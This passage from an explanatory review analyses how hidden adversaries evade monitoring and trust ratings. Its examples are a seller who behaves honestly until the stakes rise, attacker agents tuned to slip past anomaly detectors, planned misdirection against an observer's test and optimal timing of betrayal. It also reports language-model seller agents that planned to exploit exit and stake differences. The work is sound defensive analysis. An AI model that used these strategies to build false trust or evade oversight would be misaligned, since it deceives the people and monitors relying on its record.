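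CUSUM would catch the sneaky seller quickly by statisticians' measure of delay. With the likelihood ratio of 30 from the earlier example, each missing laptop adds 3.4 nats, so the third complaint would take the total past the threshold of 9.2. But everyone who bought from the batch will have paid before the first complaint arrives.

### Planning against the test

The saboteurs in these examples chose a failure rate and kept to it. *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Ralston and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that plans every move with its opponent's sequential test in mind.

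In one model, a blue team steers a vehicle and tries to keep its speed close to a set schedule with little effort. A red team sees only the vehicle's position. The blue team has a second control that shifts the position but doesn't help with the task, so an honest team would never use it. The blue team assumes that the red team uses Wald's test to decide whether this control is idle or following a particular pattern, and it wants the red team to choose the pattern. Its plan minimises a penalty for speed errors and effort, minus λ times the expected log likelihood ratio in favour of the pattern, where λ sets the weight given to misdirection.

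| λ | Expected log likelihood ratio | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −96.98 | 0.33 |
| 0.025 | −87.26 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | −78.14 | 0.78 |
| 0.075 | −69.55 | 1.32 |

The figures in the table are averages over 10,000 simulated runs. The blue team's cost rises faster as it misdirects more, since the first 10 nats or so add 0.11 and the last 9 add 0.54. By then its cost has quadrupled, but the log likelihood ratio is still about −70, which would leave the red team practically certain that the second control was idle. The blue team could misdirect more, because the highest λ in the table is only 12 per cent of the maximum that the model allows. At the maximum, the second control follows the pattern exactly and the test would favour the pattern.

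The imagined test also uses the vehicle's speed, which the real red team can't observe. The figures therefore show how much evidence the blue team thinks it is creating, and the red team might draw a different conclusion.

As a countermeasure, Zhou and colleagues give the red team spies who learn the blue team's pattern and replace it with another. The red team would ideally replace it with no pattern at all, because the two hypotheses would then be identical and the blue team would have no reason to use the second control. The blue team would probably not accept that, so the model penalises replacements that differ too much from the original. In a separate experiment with different settings, the expected log likelihood ratio was 23.21 with the original pattern and between 0.04 and 5.00 with the replacements, depending on the penalty. When the teams played repeatedly, the misdirection had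 almost disappeared after two rounds. The countermeasure works only if the blue team accepts the altered pattern each time, and Zhou and colleagues concede that it might not.

### Watching for anything unusual

An observer who uses Wald's test or CUSUM in this form has to specify in advance how a hostile agent behaves. Anomaly detection avoids this by flagging behaviour she did not expect, without explaining it. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on teams of programs that had learned by trial and error to earn a shared reward. In each test, an attacker took control of one member's actions and the other members tried to detect it.

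Each member has a neural network for every teammate. The network learns from 20,000 episodes of normal play to predict the probability of each action the teammate might take next, using only what that member can see. The member then scores the action the teammate actually takes:

z = ln [P(action taken) / P(most probable action)]

The score is zero when a teammate takes the most likely action and negative otherwise. Dividing by the highest probability accounts for situations where many actions are about equally likely and an unpredicted choice is therefore weak evidence. The member averages the scores over time and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold. An alarm from any member counts as a detection.

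Kazari and colleagues ran 400 episodes per attack in four games: two battles from the video game StarCraft II, a chase, and a food-gathering game. They measured the detector's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that an attacked episode looks more abnormal than a normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Against an attacker that chose actions to minimise the team's reward, the AUC was 1 in both battles, 0.980 in the chase and 0.979 in food-gathering. When the attacker instead distorted what its victim saw, the AUC ranged from 0.873 to 0.999. In the larger battle, detection took fewer than 10 of a possible 150 steps on average, with almost no false alarms. It took longer in the chase, where all five actions were about equally likely at the start.

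Kazari and colleagues also trained attackers that knew the detector and earned extra reward for keeping the scores high. In three of the four settings, these attackers had to behave more like the original teammate to avoid detection, and so did less harm. In the food-gathering game, however, one attacker did as much damage as one that ignored the detector, and the team noticed it only about 20 per cent of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that team members may have seen too little of what their teammates saw, or that the game needed such exact coordination that a small deviation could ruin it.

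*Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) combines this approach with CUSUM for actions on a continuous scale, such as the force of a motor. If a teammate's actions follow the bell curve that the network predicts, their average score is −d/2 in every situation, where d is the number of quantities the teammate controls. The members therefore run one CUSUM for scores below this average and another for scores above it. The second can catch an attacker that tries to look normal by always taking the most expected action, because honest agents' actions vary more.

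Across four simulated tasks, the AUC against the most damaging attack was between 0.993 and 0.999. It fell to 0.581 for an attack that made small changes to the victim's actions, but that attack lowered the team's reward only from 228.6 to 215.1. Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection. But in their tests on a chase game called World Comm, the AUC was only 0.677 for an attacker that acted at random, even though this attacker cut the reward from 37.6 to 30.4, about two-thirds of the damage done by the worst attack.

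## Trust ratings and agents that behave well until the stakes rise

Most marketplaces count how often each seller has kept his word and turn the count into a trust rating, which is simpler than a sequential test.

### From a record to a number

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, treat each seller as if he had a fixed but unknown probability of behaving well, and start by considering every value of that probability equally likely. After some good and bad sales, the possible values follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that narrows as evidence accumulates. Its mean is the rating:

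rating = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

A newcomer gets 1/2, and a seller with seven good sales and one bad one gets 8/10. A half-satisfied buyer can add 0.5 to both the good and the bad count. Combining several buyers' reports only requires adding their counts, provided no report is counted twice.

Because a seller may change, Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. The marketplace multiplies both old counts by λ before it adds a new report. If λ is 0.9, a seller who follows 20 good sales with three failures drops from 0.91 to 0.67. Without forgetting, he would drop only from 0.95 to 0.84. Forgetting also caps ratings, at 0.917 when λ is 0.9, so buyers can hardly tell a seller with forty perfect sales from one with four thousand.

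A trust vector, which Ray and Chakraborty proposed in 2004, keeps a separate rating for each kind of task. Seymour and Peterson give the example of an agent that is reliable at cleaning but cheats on purchases, so others can keep working with it on cleaning. A seller who has honestly sold 20 phone cases would have a rating of 0.95 for phone cases and 1/2 for laptops, which is reasonable because nobody has bought a laptop from him. But an honest seller who starts selling laptops also begins at 1/2. The method also depends on the marketplace having separate categories for the goods a cheat sells honestly and the goods he cheats on. If it has one category for all electronics, the seller's 0.95 from phone cases also applies to his laptops.

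Seymour and Peterson compared trust vectors with their own decision model in a game where the stakes double each time two agents cooperate, and either agent can betray the other or reset the stakes. Their trust vectors reduced the weight of old events by 5 per cent at each step, and this fading memory made the agents suspicious. Betrayals made up only 3.1 per cent of these agents' actions, compared with 7.4 per cent under the decision model, largely because they kept resetting the stakes. Resets made up 21.4 per cent of their actions, compared with 3.0 per cent under the decision model, and they earned 14 per cent less on average.

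### Asking other buyers

A buyer who has never dealt with a seller has to rely on other buyers who have. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) describes a model of the same name in which a buyer first computes the beta rating from her own dealings with the seller. She then calculates her confidence, the probability that the seller's true reliability lies within a chosen margin of the rating. With a margin of 0.1, her confidence after 20 good purchases is 96 per cent. If her confidence is below a minimum she set in advance, she asks other buyers for their counts and adds them to her own.

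These advisers may lie, and one who claims a very large number of dealings can outweigh all the others. In an example from Teacy and colleagues, a seller has a rating of 0.66 based on about 800 dealings. A report of about 400 dealings, half of them bad, lowers the rating to 0.61, but a report of about 10,000, also half bad, lowers it to 0.51.

TRAVOS therefore weights each report by the adviser's own record. The buyer checks how her dealings turned out with sellers to whom the adviser gave similar ratings in the past. Suppose he rated ten sellers above 0.8 and she later bought from each of them. If all ten delivered, the model puts the accuracy of his next such report at 0.91. If only five delivered, it puts the accuracy at 0.01. An adviser she knows nothing about starts at 0.2. The lower the accuracy, the closer the model moves the report towards no information, and it reduces very large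 counts the most.

Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with a version of the beta system that discards reports far from the average, using 101 simulated sellers and 20 advisers. When half of the advisers lied as misleadingly as they could, both methods did better than rating every seller 0.5, and TRAVOS improved as the buyer learned which advisers to ignore. Both methods did worse than rating every seller 0.5 when all 20 advisers lied.

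TRAVOS assumes that an agent's behaviour does not change over time and that all its dealings involve similar obligations. Teacy and colleagues call the first assumption unsafe. An agent may also behave differently from one kind of obligation to another, as the sneaky seller does, so they say it is best to assess an agent separately for each kind.

### Twenty small sales

Suppose a seller has completed 20 small sales honestly. His rating is 21/22, or about 0.95, and a buyer is deciding whether to order a laptop from him.

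Suppose also that one seller in ten is sneaky. Each delivered phone case has a likelihood ratio of 1, as before, so after 20 of them the probability that the seller is sneaky is still 10 per cent.

To predict what will happen to her laptop, she has to allow for both types. With the delivery rates from the marketplace example, where honest sellers deliver 97 per cent of laptops and sneaky ones 10 per cent, the calculation is:

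P(laptop arrives) = 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.883

Her risk of losing the money is therefore about 12 per cent, while the rating implies less than 5. If the laptop costs $1,000 and is worth $1,100 to her, her expected loss is $29, whereas the rating implies an expected gain of $50. A longer record makes the rating more misleading, because after 200 phone cases it exceeds 0.99 but the probability that the laptop arrives is still 0.883.

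The rating is a sound estimate of how likely the next phone case is to arrive. But the beta model assigns each agent a single probability of success that never changes (ElSalamouny et al., 2009). The sneaky seller has one probability for cheap goods and another for expensive goods, and his record contains evidence only about the cheap ones.

One delivered laptop would be more informative than any number of phone cases. Its likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.97, which would reduce the probability that the seller is sneaky from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. But somebody has to risk ordering it, and a seller who plans to steal ten laptops may deliver one first.

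### How much cheating pays

*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) simulated sellers who planned their cheating, whereas earlier research had often tested ratings against sellers who cheated at random. The simulated market had 100 buyers, 250 honest sellers, 250 who cheated on half of their sales at random, and 250 who followed one of several attacks. Buyers paid immediately, found out 14 days later whether the seller had cheated them, and always reported the truth. An honest seller kept a quarter of the price as profit. A cheat who sent nothing kept all of it, so one theft earned as much as four honest sales at the same price.

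The table gives the average cheat's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's, over the second half of a 1,000-day run. A figure above 100 per cent means that cheating was more profitable than honesty. The first column is for buyers who rely only on their own experience, and the last is for Kerr and Cohen's system of trust units.

| Seller's behaviour | Own experience | Beta rating | TRAVOS | Trust units |
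|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats at random on half of sales | 122% | 63% | 58% | 0% |
| Honest on small sales, cheats on large ones | 146% | 126% | 225% | 35% |
| Honest for 45 days, cheats for 15, then opens new accounts | 139% | 59% | 74% | 101% |
| Always cheats and keeps opening new accounts | 5,573% | 229% | 310% | 292% |
| Offers the same goods through many accounts | 332% | 307% | 318% | 521% |
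| Runs several attacks at once | 6,765% | 288% | 613% | 578% |

Most of the systems pass the usual test, shown in the first row. A fifth system, not shown in the table, also passed it but failed against every planned attack.

The second row is a variant of the sneaky seller's method in which he stays in business, making enough honest small sales to keep his rating up while he steals on large ones. Someone who delivers nine phone cases for every laptop he steals can keep a beta rating of about 0.9 indefinitely. TRAVOS did worse than the plain beta rating against this method. Kerr and Cohen suggest this is because a buyer with enough experience of a seller no longer takes other people's warnings about him into account. In the example above, 20 purchases could be enough.

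In the third row, the seller alternates between good and bad conduct, and leaves as the complaints arrive. The beta rating withstood this attack because buyers had already found sellers they trusted and preferred them to newcomers. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that a malicious agent that alternates like this can always choose a cycle length that exploits four kinds of trust model indefinitely, including probabilistic ones. No single cycle length works forever against a fifth model, AER, because regaining the same level of trust takes more good behaviour after each cycle. However, AER could also penalise an honest seller whose courier is unreliable, and a cheat who can open a new account does not need to regain trust.

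Rating systems in general are vulnerable to agents that open new accounts. In *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models*, Such (2013) points out that an agent with a bad reputation has good reason to change its identity and start again. The beta rating gives a newcomer 1/2, which is higher than the rating of any agent with more failures than successes.

Kerr and Cohen's re-entering cheats never made an honest sale. They also advertised every product, including those they could not supply, which kept buyers from finding honest sellers. If one honest account competes with nine that belong to a cheat, and all ten have the same rating, the buyer has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the honest one and learning that she can trust it. In the fifth row, a seller can use the same flooding to gain extra sales without cheating anyone.

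A cheat doesn't have to know which system the marketplace uses, because he can try each attack from a different account. The accounts that fail only stop attracting customers. The sellers in the last row did this with every attack except flooding.

Two-thirds of the sellers in these simulations were dishonest, so the percentages might be quite different in a real market. Kerr and Cohen reply that profitable cheating would attract more cheats. The simulations otherwise favoured the ratings, because buyers never lied and nobody tuned the attacks.

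Sellers run by language models seem to find some of these attacks without instruction. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) probed the intentions of such sellers in a market where reputation was the only safeguard. All of them planned to exploit their exit from the market, when they would no longer need a good reputation. About 23 per cent intended to exploit the difference between small and large sales, and 16 per cent the delay before ratings catch up. These figures measure intentions rather than completed frauds.

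### Advisers who pretend to be honest

Advisers, like sellers, can build a good reputation in order to misuse it. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016), in *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, asked whether telling the truth for a while and then lying, known as a camouflage attack, is the most harmful thing an adviser can do. They measured how much a buyer can still learn from his reports. If O is what the adviser observed about a seller and R is what he reported, the information leakage is:

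I = H(O) − H(O | R)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit when a seller is equally likely to be good or bad, and 0 when the buyer is certain. An honest report takes the buyer from 1 bit to 0, so it leaks 1 bit. A worthless report leaks nothing, so reports that leak less do more harm.

If a proportion p of advisers are honest and the others tell the truth with probability a, a report is true with probability p + (1 − p)a. The report is worthless when this probability is one half, and dishonest advisers can make it one half whenever they are at least half of the total. If they outnumber the honest advisers, they have to tell the truth occasionally, because a buyer who knew that most reports were false could reverse them.

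Suppose that 80 per cent of advisers are honest and that an adviser gives five reports, which could leak up to 5 bits. The formulas of Wang and colleagues give these totals:

| What dishonest advisers do | Leakage if the buyer never learns which reports were true | Leakage if she always learns afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Always lie | 1.39 bits | 4.28 bits |
| Tell the truth four times, then lie | 4.28 bits | 4.28 bits |
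| Follow the most harmful strategy | 1.39 bits | 3.29 bits |

Camouflage is never the most harmful strategy. It wastes four chances to lie if the buyer never checks. If she always checks, the most harmful adviser tells the truth the first time with probability 15/31, just under one half, and keeps mixing truth and lies to stay hard to predict. All five reports are then worthless to her only if at most 1 in 32 advisers is honest, compared with half if she never checks.

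Wang and colleagues conclude that camouflage is not very harmful, but their measure counts every report equally. An adviser who tells the truth about four sellers of phone cases and then lies about a seller of laptops still leaks 4.28 bits out of 5, but the buyer loses $1,000. The result is therefore little evidence of how much harm an adviser does when he saves his lie for an expensive sale.

The measure also assumes a buyer who knows the possible strategies and draws every available conclusion from them. Existing methods fall short of this. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2015) found in *Using Information Theory to Improve the Robustness of Trust Systems* that several popular trust models could not assess sellers accurately when advisers behaved as harmfully as possible. Muller, Wang and colleagues (2016) found in *How to Use Information Theory to Mitigate Unfair Rating Attacks* that blocking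 suspicious advisers can only make a system less robust, though less suspicious advisers are preferable if the buyer can use only a few reports. Observing the transactions themselves does help.

### What the remedies cost

An obvious response to the sneaky seller is to weight each sale by its value, which the beta system allows. If every $100 of sales counts as one report, twenty $10 phone cases count as two, and the seller's rating is 0.75 instead of 0.95. A stolen $1,000 laptop then counts as ten failures and lowers his rating to 0.21. He can still reach 0.99 by selling phone cases, but he needs about 1,000 sales instead of about 100, and so does an honest seller of cheap goods.

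Kerr and Cohen's trust units are a stricter version. To make a sale, a seller has to set aside units in proportion to its price. He gets them back with a few more if he delivers, and loses them if he cheats. This cut the profit from cheating on large sales to 35 per cent of an honest seller's. But newcomers must be given some units to start, and a cheat who opens new accounts gets a new allowance each time, which is why re-entry earned 292 per cent of an honest seller's profit. An established seller whose business is not growing also accumulates more units than he needs, and he can cheat with the surplus without reducing his normal trade.

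Forgetting old ratings faster exposes a seller sooner after he starts cheating, but it also erases past thefts sooner. With λ at 0.9, a theft loses 99 per cent of its weight after 44 more sales, so a thief can restore his rating by honestly selling 44 phone cases. Forgetting doesn't prevent the first theft, because all the recent evidence is good. *MiniRep* (2026), a system for debates between language-model agents, combines an agent's record with its behaviour on the current task to reveal sudden changes. This works in a debate because the other agents can read an argument before they act on it, but a laptop buyer has to pay before she sees anything.

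Entry costs are meant to stop cheats from opening many accounts and rating themselves. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) shows how cheap manipulation can be without them. It examines ERC-8004, a decentralised system where AI agents have public ratings and leaving feedback costs only a transaction fee. In the median case, one report was enough to lift an agent's score past 90. On Base, the cheapest of the three networks compared, this cost $0.0027, while the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times as much. The ratio is approximate because payments are difficult to match to agents.

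*AGNT2* (2026) proposes a deposit for each identity and a rating that rewards dealing with many partners more than dealing often. It concedes that the deposit would be a weaker defence against an adversary with the resources of a state. Deposits are also hard on honest newcomers. A deposit would have to exceed $5,000 to deter a seller from stealing five $1,000 laptops. An honest seller who makes $2.50 on each phone case would then have to put up more than the profit from 2,000 sales before making his first.

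*Anduin* (2026) instead calculates ratings from payments agents have settled, tracing connections from the providers a buyer already uses to the one she is considering. The aim is to make manipulation through fake identities expensive. But the sneaky seller does not need fake identities, because real customers paid for his phone cases.

### Comparing promises with actions

All of these ratings look backwards. Ružejnikov and Guy (2025), in *MDP-Based Analysis of Agent Interactions*, consider agents that also share their policies, meaning rules that specify what they will do in each state of the world. Everyone can see the current state and, afterwards, what the others did, but not what they wanted. A false report need not be hostile, so Ružejnikov and Guy classify reports by both truthfulness and intent:

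| | Cooperative intent | Hostile intent |
|---|---|---|
| True report | A self-driving car says that it will give way at a junction, and does | A trading program announces that it will undercut its rivals, and does |
| False report | A player in a strategy game pretends to threaten a secret ally in order to mislead a third player | A robot claims that it will explore a valuable area so that another robot goes elsewhere |

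Agents can also get in each other's way by accident, as when two warehouse robots block the same aisle.

Ružejnikov and Guy rule out deliberate help or harm between two agents that have no goal states in common. They define an agent's goal states as those where its reward depends on what it does or what happens next, so agents that share none have no reason to help or obstruct each other. An observer who could estimate other agents' rewards might use this to clear some of them of suspicion. It can't clear anyone in a marketplace, because the buyer and the seller both have a stake in the same sale.

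For the remaining cases, they suggest that the observer estimate each agent's policy from its actions and merge this estimate with the policy the agent reported, using the similarity between the two to judge whether the report is truthful. They present this as groundwork and report no tests. The sneaky seller would claim that he delivers everything he sells, and 20 delivered phone cases would match that claim. His real policy differs from it only when someone orders a laptop, so the comparison would raise the buyer's trust for the same reason the beta rating did. She could test the claim by ordering a laptop, but that would risk the $1,000 she is trying to protect.

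## When a concealed adversary gains by waiting

A seller who plans to steal has to choose which sale to steal from. If he keeps the money for the first laptop anyone orders, he may miss an order for ten laptops next month. If he waits for the larger order, it may never come, or the marketplace may find him out first. The record buyers see depends on how he chooses.

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, found the same choice between acting now and waiting behind many military surprises. A double agent, a cracked code or a new weapon can surprise an enemy, but using it usually risks revealing it. In the Second World War, British intelligence controlled German spies who sent home enough true information to be believed, and later used them to mislead Hitler about where the D-Day landings would take place. Using the spies to lie earlier would have put the D-Day deception at risk.

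Axelrod illustrates the problem with a die. A player rolls until he decides to stop, and a higher final roll pays more, but waiting costs money. Axelrod's figures fit a game in which every roll costs $3.50 and the last one pays $3 per spot. On average, a player who stops at the first roll wins $7, one who waits for a three or more wins $8.25, which is the best he can do, and one who waits for a six loses $3. The best policy in Axelrod's model is always to wait until the stakes reach some threshold, then act.

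Informants can use the same policy by telling the truth at first. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers someone who must decide whether to trust an agent whose motives are uncertain. The agent becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, so an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend until a matter is important enough to lie about. Until then the enemy is useful, which makes it harder to justify dropping him on suspicion alone.

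### A rule for a single betrayal

An invented case shows how the threshold arises. An agent is offered a series of deals whose stakes vary at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and it sees each stake s before deciding whether to cooperate or betray. If it betrays, it gains s and nobody deals with it again. If it cooperates, it gains nothing now but can betray later. The agent values a gain in the next round at d times the same gain now, where d is less than 1.

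Let V be the value of an unused betrayal before the agent sees the next stake. Waiting is worth dV, so the agent betrays when s is greater than c = dV. With probability c the stake is too low and the agent is left with c, the value of waiting. With probability 1 − c it betrays, and it then gains (1 + c)/2 on average. Therefore:

V = c × c + (1 − c)(1 + c)/2 = (1 + c²)/2

c = d(1 + c²)/2

The solution between 0 and 1 is c = (1 − √(1 − d²))/d.

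| d | Betrays when the stake is above | Average number of deals, including the betrayal | Average stake when it betrays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 1.4 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 2.7 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 7.6 | 0.93 |
| 0.999 | 0.96 | 23 | 0.98 |

Patient adversaries therefore look honest for longer and do more harm when they stop. They also give the observer less evidence, because only deals above the threshold can distinguish this agent from an honest one, and these fall from 37 per cent of all deals when d is 0.9 to 13 per cent when d is 0.99.

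The rule changes if honest deals are profitable. If the agent earns 10 per cent of the stake whenever it cooperates, and d is 0.9, the threshold rises from 0.63 to 0.76. Once the profit reaches about 18 per cent, the agent never betrays, because even the largest theft is worth less than continuing to cooperate. With d at 0.99, a profit of 2 per cent is enough to prevent betrayal. Patience thus makes a pure thief more dangerous, but it can keep a trader honest permanently if a single theft would end its trading. In Kerr and Cohen's simulated markets, theft often didn't end trading, because cheats could open new accounts.

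### The risk of waiting

A hidden weapon can also become useless before anyone fires it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, apply the 1979 model to attacks that exploit an unknown flaw in a target's software. They describe each attack by two probabilities. Stealth, S, is the probability that it will still work next time if the attacker uses it now. Persistence, P, is the probability that it will still work next time if he does not. With a discount rate w and a threshold T, the value of having the attack available is:

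V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + Pr(s < T) × wPV

G(T) is the average gain when the attacker strikes. The betrayal rule above is the special case in which d is w times P and S is zero, because a known traitor gets no second chance.

In their example, the stakes are the roll of a die, w is 0.9, and using the attack halves its chance of survival. The attacker should strike on any roll if Persistence is 0.1, but wait for a four or more if it is 1. Higher Stealth favours striking sooner, because he will probably be able to strike again. With Persistence at 0.8, he should wait for a three or more when Stealth is 0.1, but strike on any roll when Stealth is 0.8. Waiting is most useful when an attack is easy to notice, when it remains usable if held back, and when rare occasions matter far more than the rest. The sneaky seller meets the first condition, since his victims complain, and the second, since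 honest sales do not expose him. Whether he meets the third depends on what the marketplace lets him sell.

Axelrod and Iliev compare the model with real attacks. Stuxnet, a program that damaged about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, relied on four unknown software flaws, so it probably had low Persistence. It was stealthy enough to avoid detection for 17 months. Under the model, an attacker should use such a weapon early, as apparently happened. Iran's later attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco was not stealthy at all, which would normally favour waiting, but Axelrod and Iliev attribute its haste to the high stakes Iran saw in showing that it could respond. These cases support the model only weakly, because the stakes were estimated after the attacks and almost any timing looks rational if one can choose the stakes to fit it.

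### How much to reveal

The thief hides what he intends to do, but an adversary may also hide knowledge about the world that the observer lacks, and may reveal it by acting on it. In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how much of such knowledge a player should reveal. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2008) describes their model. Chance selects one of several games, and only player 1 learns which. The two players then play that game repeatedly, and whatever one gains the other loses. Each sees the other's moves, though not necessarily the payoffs, and both care about their long-run average payoff.

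Suppose an intruder tries to enter one of two offices, A and B, each night to photograph papers, while a guard watches one of them. Only one office contains secrets, and it is the same one every night. He knows which it is, while she thinks it is A with probability p. Each night he scores 1 if he enters the office with the secrets while she is guarding the other, and 0 otherwise. In the morning she can tell which office he tried, but not what he photographed.

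| | Secrets in A: she leaves A open | Secrets in A: she leaves B open | Secrets in B: she leaves A open | Secrets in B: she leaves B open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He tries A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| He tries B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the adversary always tries the office that holds the secrets, he succeeds on the first night with probability one half when p is one half. The guard then knows where the secrets are and stays there, so the adversary's long-run average is 0.

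He does better by acting as if he did not know. He tries A with probability 1 − p and B with probability p, wherever the secrets are. His expected score is (1 − p) × p if she leaves A open and p × (1 − p) if she leaves B open, so it is the same whatever she does, and equals 1/4 when p = 1/2. Concealment halves his expected score on the first night, and he has made up the difference by the end of the second.

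If the signs of the payoffs are reversed, the adversary does better to reveal his secret than to hide it. Suppose two offices each have an alarm, but only one alarm works. The intruder knows which one, but the guard does not, and she can switch on only one alarm each night. He loses 1 if he enters the office with the working alarm while it is on. If he hides his knowledge by choosing an office at random, he loses 1/4 per night on average, assuming each alarm is equally likely to be the working one. If he always enters the other office, he loses nothing. The guard soon works out which alarm is broken, but she can't use that information against him, so full revelation is his best strategy.

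Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers both cases. Let u(p) be the long-run value to player 1 of playing without revealing anything when player 2's belief is p. The value of the whole game is the concave envelope of u, written cav u(p). This is the lowest curve that is nowhere below u and never bends upwards, like a string stretched tightly over u. In the first game, u is p(1 − p), which is already concave, so the envelope equals u and player 1 should reveal nothing. In the second game, u is −p(1 − p), which is 0 at both ends and negative between them. The envelope is therefore the straight line joining the ends, and the value is 0.

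Sometimes the best policy is to reveal part of the secret. In another of Renault's examples, when the two states are equally likely, revealing nothing and revealing everything both have a value of 0. Player 1 can do better by choosing one of two moves at random, with 3 to 1 odds that favour a different move in each state, and repeating that move forever. The first move gives player 2 evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, which shifts player 2's belief from one half to either three quarters or one quarter. The belief then stays there because the repeated moves reveal nothing more. Playing without further revelation has a value of 1 at both beliefs, so the whole strategy has a value of 1.

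Player 1 can reach the envelope because he can give player 2 any spread of beliefs that averages out to the original belief. He cannot exceed it in the long run because player 2's belief must eventually settle down. Once it has nearly stopped moving, player 1's actions hardly depend on the secret, so he earns about u at whatever belief player 2 has reached.

The theorem's error bound allows the first intruder to gain more per night from using his secret in a shorter game. With even odds, it limits his average over T nights to 1/4 + 1/√T, which is 0.35 over 100 nights and 0.26 over 10,000. The bound allows his total gain from the secret to keep growing, but only as fast as the square root of the number of nights.

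The guard can hold him to the same long-run average without knowing his strategy or deciding whether he is bluffing. She keeps a running average of how often he would have succeeded if the secrets were in A, and another for B. When only one average is above 1/4, she guards that office. When both are, she guards each office with a probability proportional to how far its average exceeds 1/4. Choosing an office at random each night would not be enough, because he could always try the one with the secrets and succeed half the time. Her strategy follows a method due to the mathematician David Blackwell, and Renault credits Elon Kohlberg with showing that it is optimal in these games.

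Unlike marketplace buyers, who come and go, this guard stays and cares about the long run. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) replaces the guard with a series of short-lived players. The theorem still holds if these players can see all past actions, but if their view is imperfect, the informed player can sometimes do strictly better.

### False reputations wear out

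Imperfect observation also hurts an agent that wants to look honest indefinitely. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies a long-lived player who meets a series of short-lived ones, like a seller who meets a series of buyers. The seller may be a committed type, who always does honest work, or an ordinary type, who does whatever pays best. Each buyer reads the public reviews before deciding whether to trust him. In the paper's example, if the buyer trusts him, the seller earns 2 for honest work and 3 for cheating. If the buyer is cautious, he earns 0 for honest work and 1 for cheating.

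They prove that if the seller is ordinary, the buyers' probability that he is committed falls to zero in the long run. This is true in every Nash equilibrium, meaning whenever neither side could gain by changing its own strategy alone. The theorem requires three things:

- Any review is possible after any conduct, so no single review proves that he cheated.
- With enough reviews, buyers can tell from their frequencies how he has been behaving.
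- Buyers have only one best response to honest conduct, and an ordinary seller who meets that response would gain in the short run by cheating.

The seller eventually loses his false reputation because noisy reviews hide each small cheat, which tempts him to keep cheating. If his reputation lasted, buyers would have no evidence to separate the two types, so they would expect both to behave the same way and would trust him. One more bad review would then hardly change their opinion. An ordinary seller would notice this and start to cheat a little, and over time the extra bad reviews would give him away. If buyers could see every action, the first cheat would expose him, and fear of exposure might keep him honest forever.

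But the theorem sets no deadline. An earlier result by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine implies that a patient ordinary seller can expect at the outset to average a payoff close to 2, as if he could commit himself to honesty. Suppose 80 per cent of honest jobs and 30 per cent of dishonest ones receive good reviews. A very patient seller whom everyone knew to be ordinary could then average at most 1.6, by the formula in Cripps and colleagues. The false reputation is therefore valuable, and if the seller is patient enough, every equilibrium begins with a long period of almost entirely honest trade.

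Detection can take a long time when each observation carries little evidence. Suppose honest sellers fail to deliver 3 per cent of orders and a cheat fails to deliver 3.5 per cent. A buyer who starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the seller is a cheat would need to observe about 22,500 of the cheat's sales to reach odds of 99 to 1. Over those sales, the cheat would keep the money for about 110 orders beyond the number an honest seller would fail to deliver.

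The sneaky seller avoids even this slow exposure. The theorem applies to an endlessly repeated game in which an ordinary seller faces the same temptation every time. The sneaky seller doesn't want to cheat on phone cases, and he doesn't need a reputation after the laptops. A seller's type may also change, as when a hacker takes over an honest seller's account. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a realistic model of lasting reputations needs some process that keeps renewing buyers' uncertainty about types, and several economists have built such models.

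### What a defender can do

One defence is to begin with small deals and raise the stakes gradually, which the economist Joel Watson has studied under the name "starting small". Its effect depends on how fast the stakes rise. Suppose that a thief gains nothing from honest deals, knows that each stake will be g times the last, and values a gain one round from now at d times the same gain today. Waiting one round turns a theft worth s into one worth dgs. If dg is greater than 1, he waits for as long as the stakes keep rising. If dg is less than 1, he steals at once, while the stakes are still small.

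With d at 0.9, the stakes therefore have to grow by less than 11 per cent per round to keep the thief from gaining by waiting, and it takes 44 rounds to get from $10 to $1,000. With d at 0.99, the limit is about 1 per cent and the same increase takes about 460 rounds. In Seymour and Peterson's game, where the stakes double after each round of cooperation, any thief with d above one half does better by waiting. Building trust gradually can make matters worse if the stakes grow too quickly, but slower growth makes honest newcomers wait longer to be trusted with large sums. The defender also has to guess how patient the thief is.

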